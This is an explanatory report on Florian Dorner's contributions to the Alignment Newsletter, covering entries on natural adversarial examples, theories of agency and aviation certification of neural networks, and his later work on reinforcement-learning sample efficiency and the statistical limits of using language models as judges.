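# Florian Dorner's summaries for the Alignment Newsletter

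## The Alignment Newsletter and Dorner's role in it

The Alignment Newsletter (AN) summarized new research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Rohin Shah created it in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley, continued it after moving to the AI company DeepMind, and wrote most of its content, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. Each entry in an issue summarized one paper, blog post or conversation, and many included a signed opinion. A small group of contributors, the summarizers, also wrote entries under their own names.

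Florian Dorner was one of these summarizers. Dorner later became a doctoral student in the Social Foundations of Computation department of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. The department's undated staff page, *Florian Dorner*, lists this position.

### From 2018 to issue #173

The first issue went out on April 9, 2018, to Shah and one test recipient. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers and two additional writers, as Shah reported in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019). By 2021 the list had grown to 2,443 without publicity, according to *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021). The share of recipients who opened an issue had fallen from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number of opens per issue had risen from about 450 to about 950. By May 2022 the newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers.

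Shah wrote for other alignment researchers and chose items based on how useful the ideas would be to them. Survey respondents mostly valued the newsletter for keeping them up to date on the field, especially on work that had not appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where much alignment research is posted. Shah also kept a public spreadsheet of every summary, and in 2021 advised busy readers to skip the weekly email and search the spreadsheet when they found an interesting paper.

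In the index of issues (Shah, 2018), *Alignment Newsletter* issues up to #53 have only a number and sometimes a date. From #54, each has a headline, such as "Doubling times for the efficiency of AI algorithms" (#99) or "The newsletter's editorial policy" (#149). The newsletter was nominally weekly, but Shah skipped some weeks and published every two weeks in the summer of 2019, so the third anniversary fell at #145 rather than #157.

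The longest break came in 2022, when the audio edition, which Robert Miles recorded, went from issue #171 on January 23 to #172 on July 5. In *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, Shah attributed the gap to a busy few months and admitted to being "a bit tired of writing it". Issue #172 had no research summaries, only a survey, two prize offers and nine job notices. Shah meant to resume but would not promise a weekly schedule. Issue #173 followed on July 21 with a full set of summaries, mostly of work on language models, and is the last in the index.

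### The reorganization of 2019

The newsletter came out fortnightly in the summer of 2019, which led Shah to put out a call for contributors. He told applicants that one person could not manage a normal-length issue every week, so their help would probably decide whether the newsletter went back to weekly. Six people joined as summarizers.

On September 28, 2019, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group where Shah was a doctoral student, announced the new arrangement in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Everyone who helped could now be paid. The newsletter had eight active summarizers, a formal application process for new ones, and standardized processes and norms. Georg Arndt took over publishing from Shah.

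Weekly publication resumed. In the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah judged the recruitment a success because training the newcomers had been easier than expected and most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries "before effectively leaving". By then nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped, and the rest wrote only occasionally. Continuing the program would have required periodic recruitment. Shah decided against that because the newsletter had changed. It now covered fewer works at greater length and had become, in Shah's words, "a newsletter about my views". Shah was still willing to take on anyone who would commit at the outset to writing about 20 summaries.

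A contributor's run was therefore likely to be short and to fall after the summer of 2019. The head count suggests the same for Dorner. The two additional writers of April 2019 and the six recruits add up to the eight whom CHAI counted in September, so Dorner came in through the 2019 call unless Dorner was one of the first two or joined later as the ninth. Neither CHAI nor Shah's 2021 retrospective named the summarizers.

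### How an entry works

An entry opens with the title of the work, its authors in brackets, and a second bracket with the byline. The first highlight of Alignment Newsletter #105, for instance, is "Modeling the Human Trajectory", by David Roodman, "summarized by Nicholas". The summary follows immediately, without introducing the summarizer. Any opinion comes in a separate paragraph with its own label, such as "Rohin's opinion". Shah sometimes added a second opinion to a contributor's entry.

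Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An "advertisement" states the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An "explanation" also conveys the key insights behind the results, explaining jargon and giving examples, so that readers don't need the paper. Over the years Shah moved from advertisements toward explanations, most fully in an issue devoted to a single topic.

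Shah's entry in #173 on "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, is a good example of an explanation. Shah began by asking how large a language model should be, and how much text it should train on, given a fixed amount of computation. Shah then gave the main result, which was that a new model called Chinchilla did better on a wide range of measures than an earlier model, Gopher, with the same amount of training computation. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on four times as much data. Shah then told readers that they could skip to the opinion, since the rest was quantitative detail.

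Let C be the computation budget, N the best number of parameters and D the best amount of data. Assume that N grows in proportion to C^a and D in proportion to C^b. Training computation is proportional to N times D, so a + b must equal 1, and only a needs to be estimated. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways. In the one Shah explained, they held the budget fixed, trained models of different sizes, fitted a parabola to the resulting losses (the models' prediction errors) and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. Repeating this for many budgets gave a = 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.5 and 0.46.

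With a and b both rounded to 0.5, ten times the computation calls for a model 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as much data. An earlier study estimated a at 0.74, which would mean a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data.

Shah's opinion follows the summary and addresses a question of Shah's own, which is what the result implies for when advanced AI will arrive. Shah argued that the date moves closer for someone who simply extrapolates progress, because the same computation now yields more capability. The date can move further away if a forecast starts by fixing the number of parameters an advanced system would need, because training a model of that size now takes more computation than people had assumed. Shah left open whether the required number of parameters should also be revised down.

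### Whose view an entry carries

The label on an opinion shows whose judgment it is. It is harder to tell whose views a summary expresses, because it mixes the claims of the work with the summarizer's choices. Shah's Chinchilla summary contains a preference ("The approach I like best") and what looks like a slip. It describes existing models as "significantly overtrained", but according to the figures in the same entry, the better model was smaller and saw more data, so the older ones had trained on too little for their size. A reader who took "overtrained" as the finding of Hoffmann and colleagues would believe the opposite of what they found.

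Shah's summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in Alignment Newsletter #80, opens with an argument for optimism. If many things could each cut the expected value of the future by 10%, little value would be left, so there must be few such things, and the prior chance that AI is one of them should be low. In the comments, one reader had checked the interview transcript and still could not see why the argument should hold. Another replied that it concerned where value lies, not what is probable. If some possible worlds are fragile and others robust, most of the expected value is in the robust ones, and it can make sense to act as if the actual world is robust, but this does not make it any more likely to be so. The second reader found the claim misleading as stated and wanted summaries of Christiano's interviews reworded. Shah's signed opinion on the entry had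 addressed a different question, whether AI risk counts as a "clean" algorithmic problem of the sort that people usually solve within ten years.

The summarizer also chooses what to emphasize. For #171, Shah condensed a dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is, and noted that others had summarized it with different emphases. Shah thought Yudkowsky and Christiano were talking past each other in a second dialogue in that issue, and so laid out their positions separately instead of summarizing the exchange. In #163, on a mathematical theory by Scott Garrabrant, Shah combined summary and opinion and warned of taking "a lot more liberty than I usually do" with the interpretation, according to the text reproduced in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. The warning implies that an ordinary summary should stay close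 to what the author would accept, with the summarizer's own ideas kept for the opinion.

By 2021 Shah was selecting articles for the newsletter partly by "how much they agree with my understanding of AI alignment", and expected that other researchers would pick quite a different set. Shah traced this to shortly after the first anniversary, when Shah's views settled and most of the contributors arrived. Shah told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, adding that a lukewarm opinion of a paper almost always improved after a talk with its authors. Shah did not explain in the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* whether contributors proposed their own items or were given them. A work's inclusion among Dorner's entries is therefore weak evidence that Dorner thought it important.

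It is less clear how much Shah changed contributors' drafts. Shah trained the newcomers, and CHAI described common standards, so some of the uniform tone across entries must come from Shah. But when an online database of AI safety papers reprinted the newsletter's summaries under the label "Shah blurb", Shah asked for a neutral label because other people had written some of them.

An opinion signed by Dorner can be read as Dorner's own view. A summary is good evidence of how Dorner understood a work and what seemed worth passing on, but a claim in it belongs to that work unless the wording marks it as Dorner's comment.

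### The byline

Bylines in the newsletter are first names or short forms of them, such as "Rohin" and "Zach" in Alignment Newsletter #94 and "Nicholas" in #105. The byline "Flo" probably refers to Florian Dorner, because the name fits and Dorner was a summarizer for the newsletter. This is not documented, and the byline has no surname to confirm it.

Shah's 2021 retrospective doesn't count entries by contributor either, so this report can't say how many Dorner wrote or when the first and last appeared. The spreadsheet of all summaries would be the best place to count them. The count can exclude #80, #172 and #173, in which Shah wrote every entry, and #163, which he wrote in full.

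## Summaries on forecasting and governance

No forecasting or governance entry with Dorner's byline has turned up yet. Dorner did co-author a research agenda on forecasting, *Forecasting AI progress* (2021), with Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Several issue titles in Shah's index concern forecasting or governance, including "Why we should rigorously measure and forecast AI progress" (#101) and "Why AI governance should find problems rather than just solving them" (#138), but the index doesn't list summarizers. Nicholas and Shah wrote the forecasting and policy entries in #105, and the text of #170 and #171 on MyPodcastData has nothing by Dorner.

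In #64, Shah credited a summary of a paper on image classifiers to "Flo Dorner", and in #66 credited another summary to "Flo". The full name in #64 makes it close to certain that "Flo" is also Dorner.

### Research priorities in the theory of agency

The #66 entry concerns how researchers should set priorities, though it is neither a forecast nor a policy proposal. It summarizes John Wentworth's post "Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?" (2019), about what a theory of agency is for. According to Dorner's summary, such a theory can help people design an artificial agent with certain properties, or it can describe agents that already exist.

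Aligning AI probably requires both design and description, but an individual researcher has to choose between them because they call for different kinds of proof. For design, it helps to prove that something with very strong properties can exist. Dorner placed most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) in this group. For description, it helps to prove weaker properties that hold for a broad class of agents.

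Dorner's example of the descriptive kind is a result that all logical inductors can be described as markets. A logical inductor is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The example is a little awkward because logical inductors are themselves idealized constructions, so it illustrates a result about a whole class better than it illustrates the study of agents already in the world.

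The summary ends with the claim that the choice between design and description is a "likely crux" in disagreements over how to develop a theory of agency. Dorner thought people should separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about means whenever they can, because this makes discussion more productive. Dorner liked the post as a clear attempt to find a common source of disagreement "on the (sub)goal level".

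The "(sub)" is needed because both camps may want aligned AI, with design and description as means to that end as well as goals for the mathematics. Agreeing on aligned AI wouldn't settle which should come first, since that can depend on practical questions, such as which theorems are within reach. Dorner did not say which use deserved priority, or whether Wentworth had found the source of the disagreement. Shah added no second opinion.

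Shah returned to the distinction in #156 (2021), linking to Wentworth's post while introducing Alex Flint's sequence "The Accumulation of Knowledge". Flint wanted a definition of when a physical region is gaining knowledge. It had to cover humans, who gain knowledge without being ideal Bayesian reasoners, who start from prior probabilities and update them correctly on all the evidence. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

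One of the four definitions used mutual information, a measure of how much the state of one thing reveals about another. By that definition a rock gains a lot of knowledge, because the light falling on it changes the electrons inside. Another definition required that knowledge guide action, but this excludes a coastline map that is destroyed before anyone uses it. Flint's failures are some evidence that describing existing agents is hard in its own right. Readers could easily miss this in Dorner's summary, which contrasts the "strong" properties needed for design with the "weaker" ones needed for description.

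## Summaries on robustness and other machine-learning research

At least three entries carry Dorner's byline, and two of them are about robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working on inputs that are altered or unlike its training data. The three works are:

- "Natural Adversarial Examples", by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, on photographs that image classifiers get wrong (#64, 2019)
- Wentworth's post on theories of agency (#66, 2019)
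- "Estimating the Brittleness of AI", on certifying AI for safety-critical work (#117, 2020), whose author appears in the newsletter as Andrew L. John

The first and last are 53 issues apart, so Dorner contributed for at least about a year.

The list is probably incomplete. Several other headlines in Shah's index are on topics Dorner might have covered, such as "Provably safe exploration through shielding" (#124) and "Underspecification as a cause of fragility to distribution shift" (#134). But a headline doesn't reliably show who wrote the summaries in an issue. The headline of #66, for example, is about robustness, while Dorner's known entry in that issue is about agency.

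### Photographs that fool image classifiers

Researchers train and test image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In 2019, most research on fooling these classifiers used artificially altered photographs. An attacker adjusts a photograph's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier mislabels it. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

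The standard defense is adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in a 2018 paper. Call the photograph x, its correct label y, the network's parameters θ and its loss L. The attacker looks for the change δ, limited to at most ε for any pixel, that makes the loss as large as possible. Training then looks for the parameters that keep this worst case small on average:

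min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice the search for δ starts from a random point within the limit, and the network trains on the altered photographs that result.

In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues doubted that such attacks mattered much. They argued that real attackers can often submit any image they like, without hiding their changes, and sometimes need only an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. They also warned that a defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs probably makes a system less secure, because ordinary inputs are much more common than attacks.

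Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a dataset of unmodified photographs that popular networks trained on ImageNet consistently misclassify. In Dorner's example, a classifier labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow plastic shovel as "banana". From cases like this, the researchers hypothesized that classifiers rely too much on color, texture and background.

According to Dorner's summary, neither adversarial training nor training on a version of ImageNet designed to make networks rely less on texture improved accuracy much. Changing the network's architecture helped more, raising accuracy from around 5% to 15%.

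It isn't surprising that adversarial training failed here. It protects against small changes to photographs like those in the training set, and a dragonfly on a shovel is not a small change to a typical dragonfly picture. The protection is narrow even for artificial changes. Daniel Kang and colleagues, whose 2019 paper appeared in #63, found that training against small pixel changes did little to protect a network from simulated snow or adversarially chosen image compression, and could even make it perform worse. The failure of the texture remedy is more informative because it counts against texture as the main cause, and the banana error looks like a mistake about color.

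Dorner thought current methods "and/or training sets" were "still far away from allowing for robust generalization", even in situations that occur naturally, and found this "not too surprising". Dorner valued the result because it might persuade people who had heavily discounted the evidence from adversarial examples because the changes were artificial. That describes the position of critics like Gilmer fairly well, although Gilmer and Hendrycks had just co-written a comment, covered in #62, urging the field to look beyond small pixel changes.

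Neither Dorner nor Shah discussed how the selection of the photographs affects the scores. Suppose two networks each classify 75% of a collection correctly but share only half of their errors. If we keep only the photographs that the first network gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%, though they are equally accurate on the full collection. Hendrycks and colleagues chose images that fool several popular networks, which should weaken this effect but not remove it. Some of the gain from 5% to 15% could therefore come from a new architecture making different mistakes rather than fewer. For the same reason, a score of 5% doesn't measure how often a classifier fails in ordinary use. Dorner's argument needed only that natural failures exist and that the usual networks share them, and the score does establish both.

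Shah added a more enthusiastic second opinion, calling the dataset a significantly better way to evaluate new robustness techniques because it is much closer to a "real world" test than artificial perturbations. This is true of the photographs themselves, but their frequency in the dataset does not reflect how often a deployed system would encounter them.

Dorner had left open whether methods or training sets were to blame, and later results suggest it was largely the training sets. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a very large collection of captioned images, loses relatively little accuracy when photographs differ in natural ways from the usual test images. One version's accuracy fell from about 60% on the ordinary images to about 53% on the shifted ones, and another's fell from about 63% to about 55%.

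In 2021 Stanislav Fort found that pixel-level attacks still worked on CLIP. Adversarial examples were easy to make, and they still worked when the labels changed. If CLIP classified an altered cat as a dog, it also labeled it a "hound" when the choices were "kitty" and "hound". Fort then put a handwritten sticker with the right answer on every test image, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but an imperceptible change to the pixels could still override the sticker. A skeptic persuaded by ImageNet-A in 2019 would have been right about the classifiers of the time, but would have learned little about how to stop attacks of this kind.

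Adversarial training on more and better data has made models more robust to attack. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California reached 74% robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They also beat the previous best model with one a third of its size, trained on three times as much data. Synthetic training images helped more as their quality rose, until they could pass for real ones.

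### Certifying a neural network for aviation

Dorner's entry in Alignment Newsletter #117 was the issue's highlight and the source of its headline, "How neural nets would fare under the TEVV framework". TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks that a system must pass before anyone uses it where failure is dangerous. The rules for certifying software are very different from those for certifying a human operator, and it is unclear which should apply to AI.

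Human operators have to pass tests of ability. These tests cover only a few situations, which is acceptable because people tend to cope with new situations better than software does. The case for treating AI the same way rests on the paper's finding that AI performance degrades smoothly on data unlike its training data, in a way that could plausibly resemble human performance. The finding surprised either Dorner or the paper's author (the wording fits either), and it holds only when nobody is attacking the system.

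The case for treating AI as software starts from the fact that it can be copied. Copies of one network share its flaws and can all fail together, which is less true of a group of people. But testers can also run many copies in parallel, so they can test much more than they could with a person.

Software for critical uses often has to meet a Safety Integrity Level (SIL), which corresponds roughly to a maximum number of failures per hour. Dorner writes that, according to the paper, an image recognition system processing 10 frames per second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even the weakest level used in aviation.

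Ten frames per second is 36,000 frames per hour. At the permitted error rate of 1 − 0.99999997, or 3 in 100 million, that is about 0.001 errors per hour, so the weakest level allows roughly one failure in a thousand hours. A classifier with 99% accuracy would make 360 errors per hour, more than 300,000 times the permitted number.

According to the paper, AI may still have a place in such systems, because engineers can build a reliable system from weaker parts if the parts fail independently or if something detects a failure early enough. For example, a system can recognize that an input is unlike its training data and switch to a safe fallback. This works in simple applications, such as a slow warehouse robot that can stop where it is. At higher levels of automation there may be no safe fallback, since a system such as an aircraft in flight can't just stop.

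Dorner agreed with the "general thrust" but thought it "a bit harsh" to compare misclassified images with catastrophic failures in aviation. In the 0.99999997 figure, every wrong label counts as a failure of the whole system, and Dorner found it hard to imagine an aviation system that would fail because of a single wrongly processed input. But Dorner added that similar inputs tend to produce similar errors, so a run of mistakes could cause a local catastrophe even in a system that can tolerate a single mistake.

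The strength of the objection depends almost entirely on that qualification. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate and the aircraft is in danger only if the classifier gets at least four frames in a row wrong, which takes 0.4 seconds. If errors are independent, the chance of four in a row is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. Such a run would begin about once in 2,800 hours, so an ordinary classifier would easily meet the weakest aviation level.

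But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If accuracy stays at 99% but each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, errors come in runs that last 10 frames on average. About 36 runs begin every hour, and 73% of them last at least four frames, which makes 26 dangerous runs per hour. The classifier then fails the standard by a factor of more than 20,000.

Dorner was therefore right that the accuracy figure is the wrong quantity to compare with a SIL, though the correct comparison may be no more favorable to AI. It would depend on how errors cluster, and neither Dorner's summary nor the opinion includes a measurement of that. Clustered errors also limit the benefit of redundant parts. Four classifiers with 99% accuracy and independent errors would all be wrong on 1 frame in 100 million, but four copies of the same network, shown the same frame, would all be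 wrong on 1 in 100.

In a second opinion on the entry, Shah guessed that people will have to treat systems based mainly on neural networks like operators, because most of the tasks these systems perform are not defined well enough to have a reliability of 0.99999997, or even one a couple of orders of magnitude worse. Humans typically score under 99% on image classification datasets because, Shah said, the correct label is often ambiguous. Predicting the next word has the same problem. If someone asks how many bonks are in a quoit, a model might give a number or call the question nonsense, and many students in an exam would give a number.

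Dorner doubted that a wrong label amounts to a system failure. Shah questioned whether there is always a fact about which label is wrong. His point is strong for general-purpose systems, because "what is this a picture of?" often has no definite answer. It is weaker for the paper's own example, because whether there is another aircraft ahead does have one. Treating AI as an operator also brings back the earlier worry that an ability test covers only a few situations.

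The findings in Dorner's two robustness entries can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In #64, classifiers fail badly on the natural photographs in ImageNet-A, while in #117 performance declines smoothly on unfamiliar data. The smooth decline is an average over many inputs, whereas ImageNet-A collects the inputs on which networks do worst. Meeting a standard of no more than 3 errors in 100 million depends on those rare bad cases, so ImageNet-A is the more relevant evidence for certification. Dorner did not compare the two findings.

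The exception for attacks still applies. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) cites programs that play the board game Go at a superhuman level but are vulnerable to attack, as evidence that impressive capabilities do not guarantee robustness.

### Whether the opinions share a concern

Only the opinion in #117 clearly shows the concern with measurement that one might expect from Dorner's later research on evaluating models. There, Dorner objected that a number did not measure what was needed for the comparison. In #64, Dorner considered what a dataset can prove, but had no complaint about it and thought it answered an objection to earlier evidence. The opinion in #66 is unrelated to measurement.

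Another theme, with slightly better support, is how a piece of work affects disputes among researchers. In #64 Dorner valued the dataset because it might change skeptics' minds, and in #66 Dorner liked Wentworth's post for locating the source of a disagreement. The theme is absent from the opinion in #117, and two cases out of three are too few to call it a habit.

The opinions are also mild. In them, Dorner did not reject any work's main claim, ask for missing experiments or question how the researchers ran the ones they reported. Dorner did not connect either robustness paper to alignment.

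## Dorner's later research and its links to the newsletter

A statement by Dorner, or an acknowledgment of Shah or the newsletter in a paper, would be strong evidence that the newsletter shaped Dorner's research. A paper that builds on a work Dorner summarized would be moderate evidence, since Dorner might have come across that work anyway. A shared subject or date is weak evidence, because the same interests could have led Dorner both to volunteer for the newsletter and to write the papers.

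### Progress in sample efficiency

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) is the closest candidate for a link to the newsletter. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Dorner estimated how quickly the amount of experience these systems need was falling.

Experience is easy to collect in a simulator but slow and expensive to collect with a real robot, and researchers had been using more and more of it. From 2015 on, the most ambitious projects on Atari video games went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion. At 60 frames per second, that is 38.6 days of play and 47.6 years. (Dorner's text has "38.6 hours", which must be a slip.) The best median score doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, but about every 23 months when they stopped at 200 million,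 so Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames.

To separate better learning from more practice, Dorner held the score constant:

sample efficiency = 1 / (samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task)

Reaching the same score with half the samples means twice the efficiency. Comparing scores at a fixed number of samples is harder to interpret, because twice the score in a game doesn't clearly mean twice the ability.

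Dorner took each algorithm's training curve from a published paper instead of rerunning the algorithm, and read off where the curve first reached the target score. Each paper contributed one data point, the lowest number of samples that any algorithm had needed by that paper's publication date. Dorner fitted an exponential curve to these points to get the doubling time. Papers that set no record still count, so long periods of stagnation rightly lengthen the estimated doubling time.

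| Tasks | What the system receives | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | Screen pixels | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated walking and running (rllab and OpenAI Gym) | Exact state of the simulation | 5 to 24 months, 11 on average |
| Simulated movement (DeepMind Control Suite) | Pixels | 4 to 9 months, 5 on average |

The Atari target is a median over the 57 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional game tester with about two hours of practice scores 100%. The doubling time is 11 months for matching DQN, the 2015 system that set the baseline, and 18 months for matching C51, a stronger system from 2017. With an 11-month doubling time, a score that once took 200 million frames would take 25 million after 33 months.

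*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) gives Dorner's doubling times as 5 to 18 months. Dorner's own ranges run from 4 to 24 months, so the narrower range omits both the fastest and the slowest results.

Dorner listed many reasons for caution. Most authors had tuned their algorithms for final score rather than sample efficiency, so a later paper could look like progress merely because its authors cared about sample efficiency. This effect can be large. Other researchers made Rainbow, an algorithm from 2017, more than ten times as sample-efficient on a set of Atari games by retuning it, mainly so that it updated its network more often per frame. The 18-month figure for C51 is based on a record that changed only once in three years. The counts also leave out the samples researchers used while developing an algorithm. None of the tasks involves a physical robot,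 although robots are the main reason to care about sample efficiency.

The trends can't continue for long either. Dorner calculated that if the fitted trend held on one of the pixel-based walking tasks, a system would reach the target score from a single sample within six and a half years. This is almost certainly impossible, so the doubling times, which describe a few years of research on popular benchmarks, are a poor basis for long-term forecasts.

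### The comparison with "AI and Efficiency"

Alignment Newsletter #99 covered OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. The study also held performance constant, but it measured computation instead of experience. Its target was the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019, training a network to that accuracy took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Doubling transistor density every two years would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

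*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* also lists the study's comparisons over shorter periods. The computation needed fell 61-fold in three years for English-to-French translation, eightfold in one year for the board-game system AlphaZero, and fivefold in three months for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. The last figure is a doubtful measure of algorithmic progress because, as Dorner pointed out, OpenAI had repeatedly changed the network during the original training, while the rerun used the final design from the start. Part of the reduction probably came from not repeating the development.

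An algorithm can learn from less experience but need more computation. One retuned version of Rainbow used 32 times as much computation per sample. If an algorithm needs a tenth of the samples but 32 times the computation for each, its total computation rises 3.2-fold. That is worthwhile for a robot that takes an hour to collect its data, but not for a simulator that can generate data quickly. Dorner thought most of the improvements in the 2021 paper added much less computation than this.

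Later estimates for language models show faster progress than the AlexNet figure. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that this requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, compared with 1.7-fold a year for the AlexNet figure's 16-month halving time.

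Dorner's paper clearly draws on the OpenAI study. Dorner described the two methods as similar, noted two shared limitations, and concluded that sample efficiency had improved at a rate comparable to that of algorithmic efficiency. If Dorner also wrote the entry in #99, the paper's use of the study would be moderate evidence of a link to the newsletter. Dorner could have written that entry, since #99 falls between Dorner's known entries in #66 and #117, but Shah's index does not name the writer. The dates would also fit such a link, since the OpenAI study came out in May 2020 and Dorner was consulting web sources for the paper from July to September.

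Even then, the newsletter would be only one of several possible routes. Dorner credited a 2019 paper by Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues with proposing this way of measuring sample efficiency. In the acknowledgements, Dorner thanked Hernandez and Ross Gruetzemacher, Dorner's co-author on the forecasting agenda, and noted doing part of the work as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. Neither the acknowledgements nor the references mention Shah or the newsletter. Unless the byline in #99 turns out to be Dorner's, the evidence linking this paper to the newsletter is weak.

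### Language models as judges

Dorner's later research includes work on evaluating language models. Because human experts are slow and expensive graders, developers often have one language model grade another's answers, a practice called LLM-as-judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how much human grading this can save when the model under evaluation is at least as good as the judge. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation News* (2025) lists the work as an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

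A judge that is usually right can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge answers 80 correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. If we use the judge's answers as the answer key, A scores 95, because its 15 mistakes all match the judge's. B has only 5 such mistakes and scores 85. The better model ranks lower because it disagrees with the judge more often when the judge is wrong.

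This example is extreme, since it assumes that A and B can correctly answer every question the judge can, but real classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to provide the answer key for ten leading models, the ranking changed a lot. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with the true grades 85% of the time can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by the same amount. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the right order.

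The pattern of a judge's mistakes matters more than their number. In another of their experiments, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but picked its wrong answers at random preserved the MMLU ranking almost perfectly.

#### Why the correction needs human grades

A correction has to establish how far the judge is off for each model. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, has humans grade a small random sample of n answers, while the judge grades those and a much larger number N. The estimate of the model's true score is:

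average judge grade on the N answers + average of (human grade − judge grade) on the n answers

The second term removes the judge's bias. More judge grades can make the first term as precise as we like, but they don't make the second more precise, because its precision depends on the number of human grades. Since the bias can differ between models, a correction worked out for one model may not be valid for another.

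*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) shows what can go wrong without those grades. Judges often prefer long answers, but correcting for length can make results worse. On a dataset called Nectar, whose reference rankings also reward detail, the method found 58% of the top two answers without the correction and 52% with it. The correction helped on a dataset where human graders did not share the judge's preference. We can't tell from judge grades alone which of these situations we are in.

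#### The twofold limit

The best version of the correction gives it a weight λ between 0 and 1 and relies on the human grades alone for the rest. Dorner and colleagues proved that, when grades are simply right or wrong and humans grade a random sample, no unbiased method can do better. Its gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge grades:

gain in effective sample size ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

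They then assumed that the judge's rate of agreement with the true grades is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. Under this assumption, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the gain is at most 2. However many answers the judge grades, the evaluators still need at least half as many human grades as they would without it.

If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, a strict judge that agrees with the true grades 90% of the time could reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 of the 900 right ones. It would then give the model a score of 80%. In this case, ρ² is 0.44 and the gain is at most 1.8.

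With 100 human grades and no judge, the standard error of the score is 3 percentage points. Adding unlimited grades from the strict judge would lower it to 2.2, while adding 100 more human grades would lower it to 2.1. The gain of 1.8 requires a weight of λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, the full correction, the judge doesn't help because its bias is exactly as hard to estimate as the score itself.

Suppose the judge makes the same number of mistakes but divides them evenly, rejecting 50 right answers and accepting 50 wrong ones. It then gives the model the correct score of 90%, but the evaluators don't know that its errors cancel, so they still have to check. Its grades are also less informative, with a ρ² of 0.20, so the gain is only 1.25. This judge saves a fifth of the human grades, compared with 44% for the strict judge, whose score is ten points off.

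In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain was usually below two, often far below. With right-or-wrong grades, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below two when Llama-3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

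The result depends heavily on the assumption about accuracy. When checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a judge may be more reliable than the model it grades. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises from 2 to 8. The limit is therefore most serious for open-ended expert work, where recognizing a good answer takes about as much skill as writing one. It also applies to human crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model.

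#### Using limits on the judge's errors

One later approach, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), uses outside knowledge of the judge's error rates in its estimate. These rates can differ between kinds of output. For example, if we already knew that the strict judge above accepts 88.9% of right answers and no wrong ones, we could divide its score of 80% by 0.889 and recover the true 90% without any human grades. The proof by Dorner and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that evaluators start with no knowledge of the error rates.

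But the knowledge has to be precise. If we know only that the judge accepts between 85% and 93% of right answers, the model's true score could be between 86% and 94%, too wide a range to rank leading models. The error rates must also hold for the new model, which is hard to know in advance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from human-graded examples, which brings back the cost of human grading. Outside knowledge is most promising where a judge's errors are stable from one model to the next, and the 2024 results are a reason to test that stability first.

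#### Links to the newsletter

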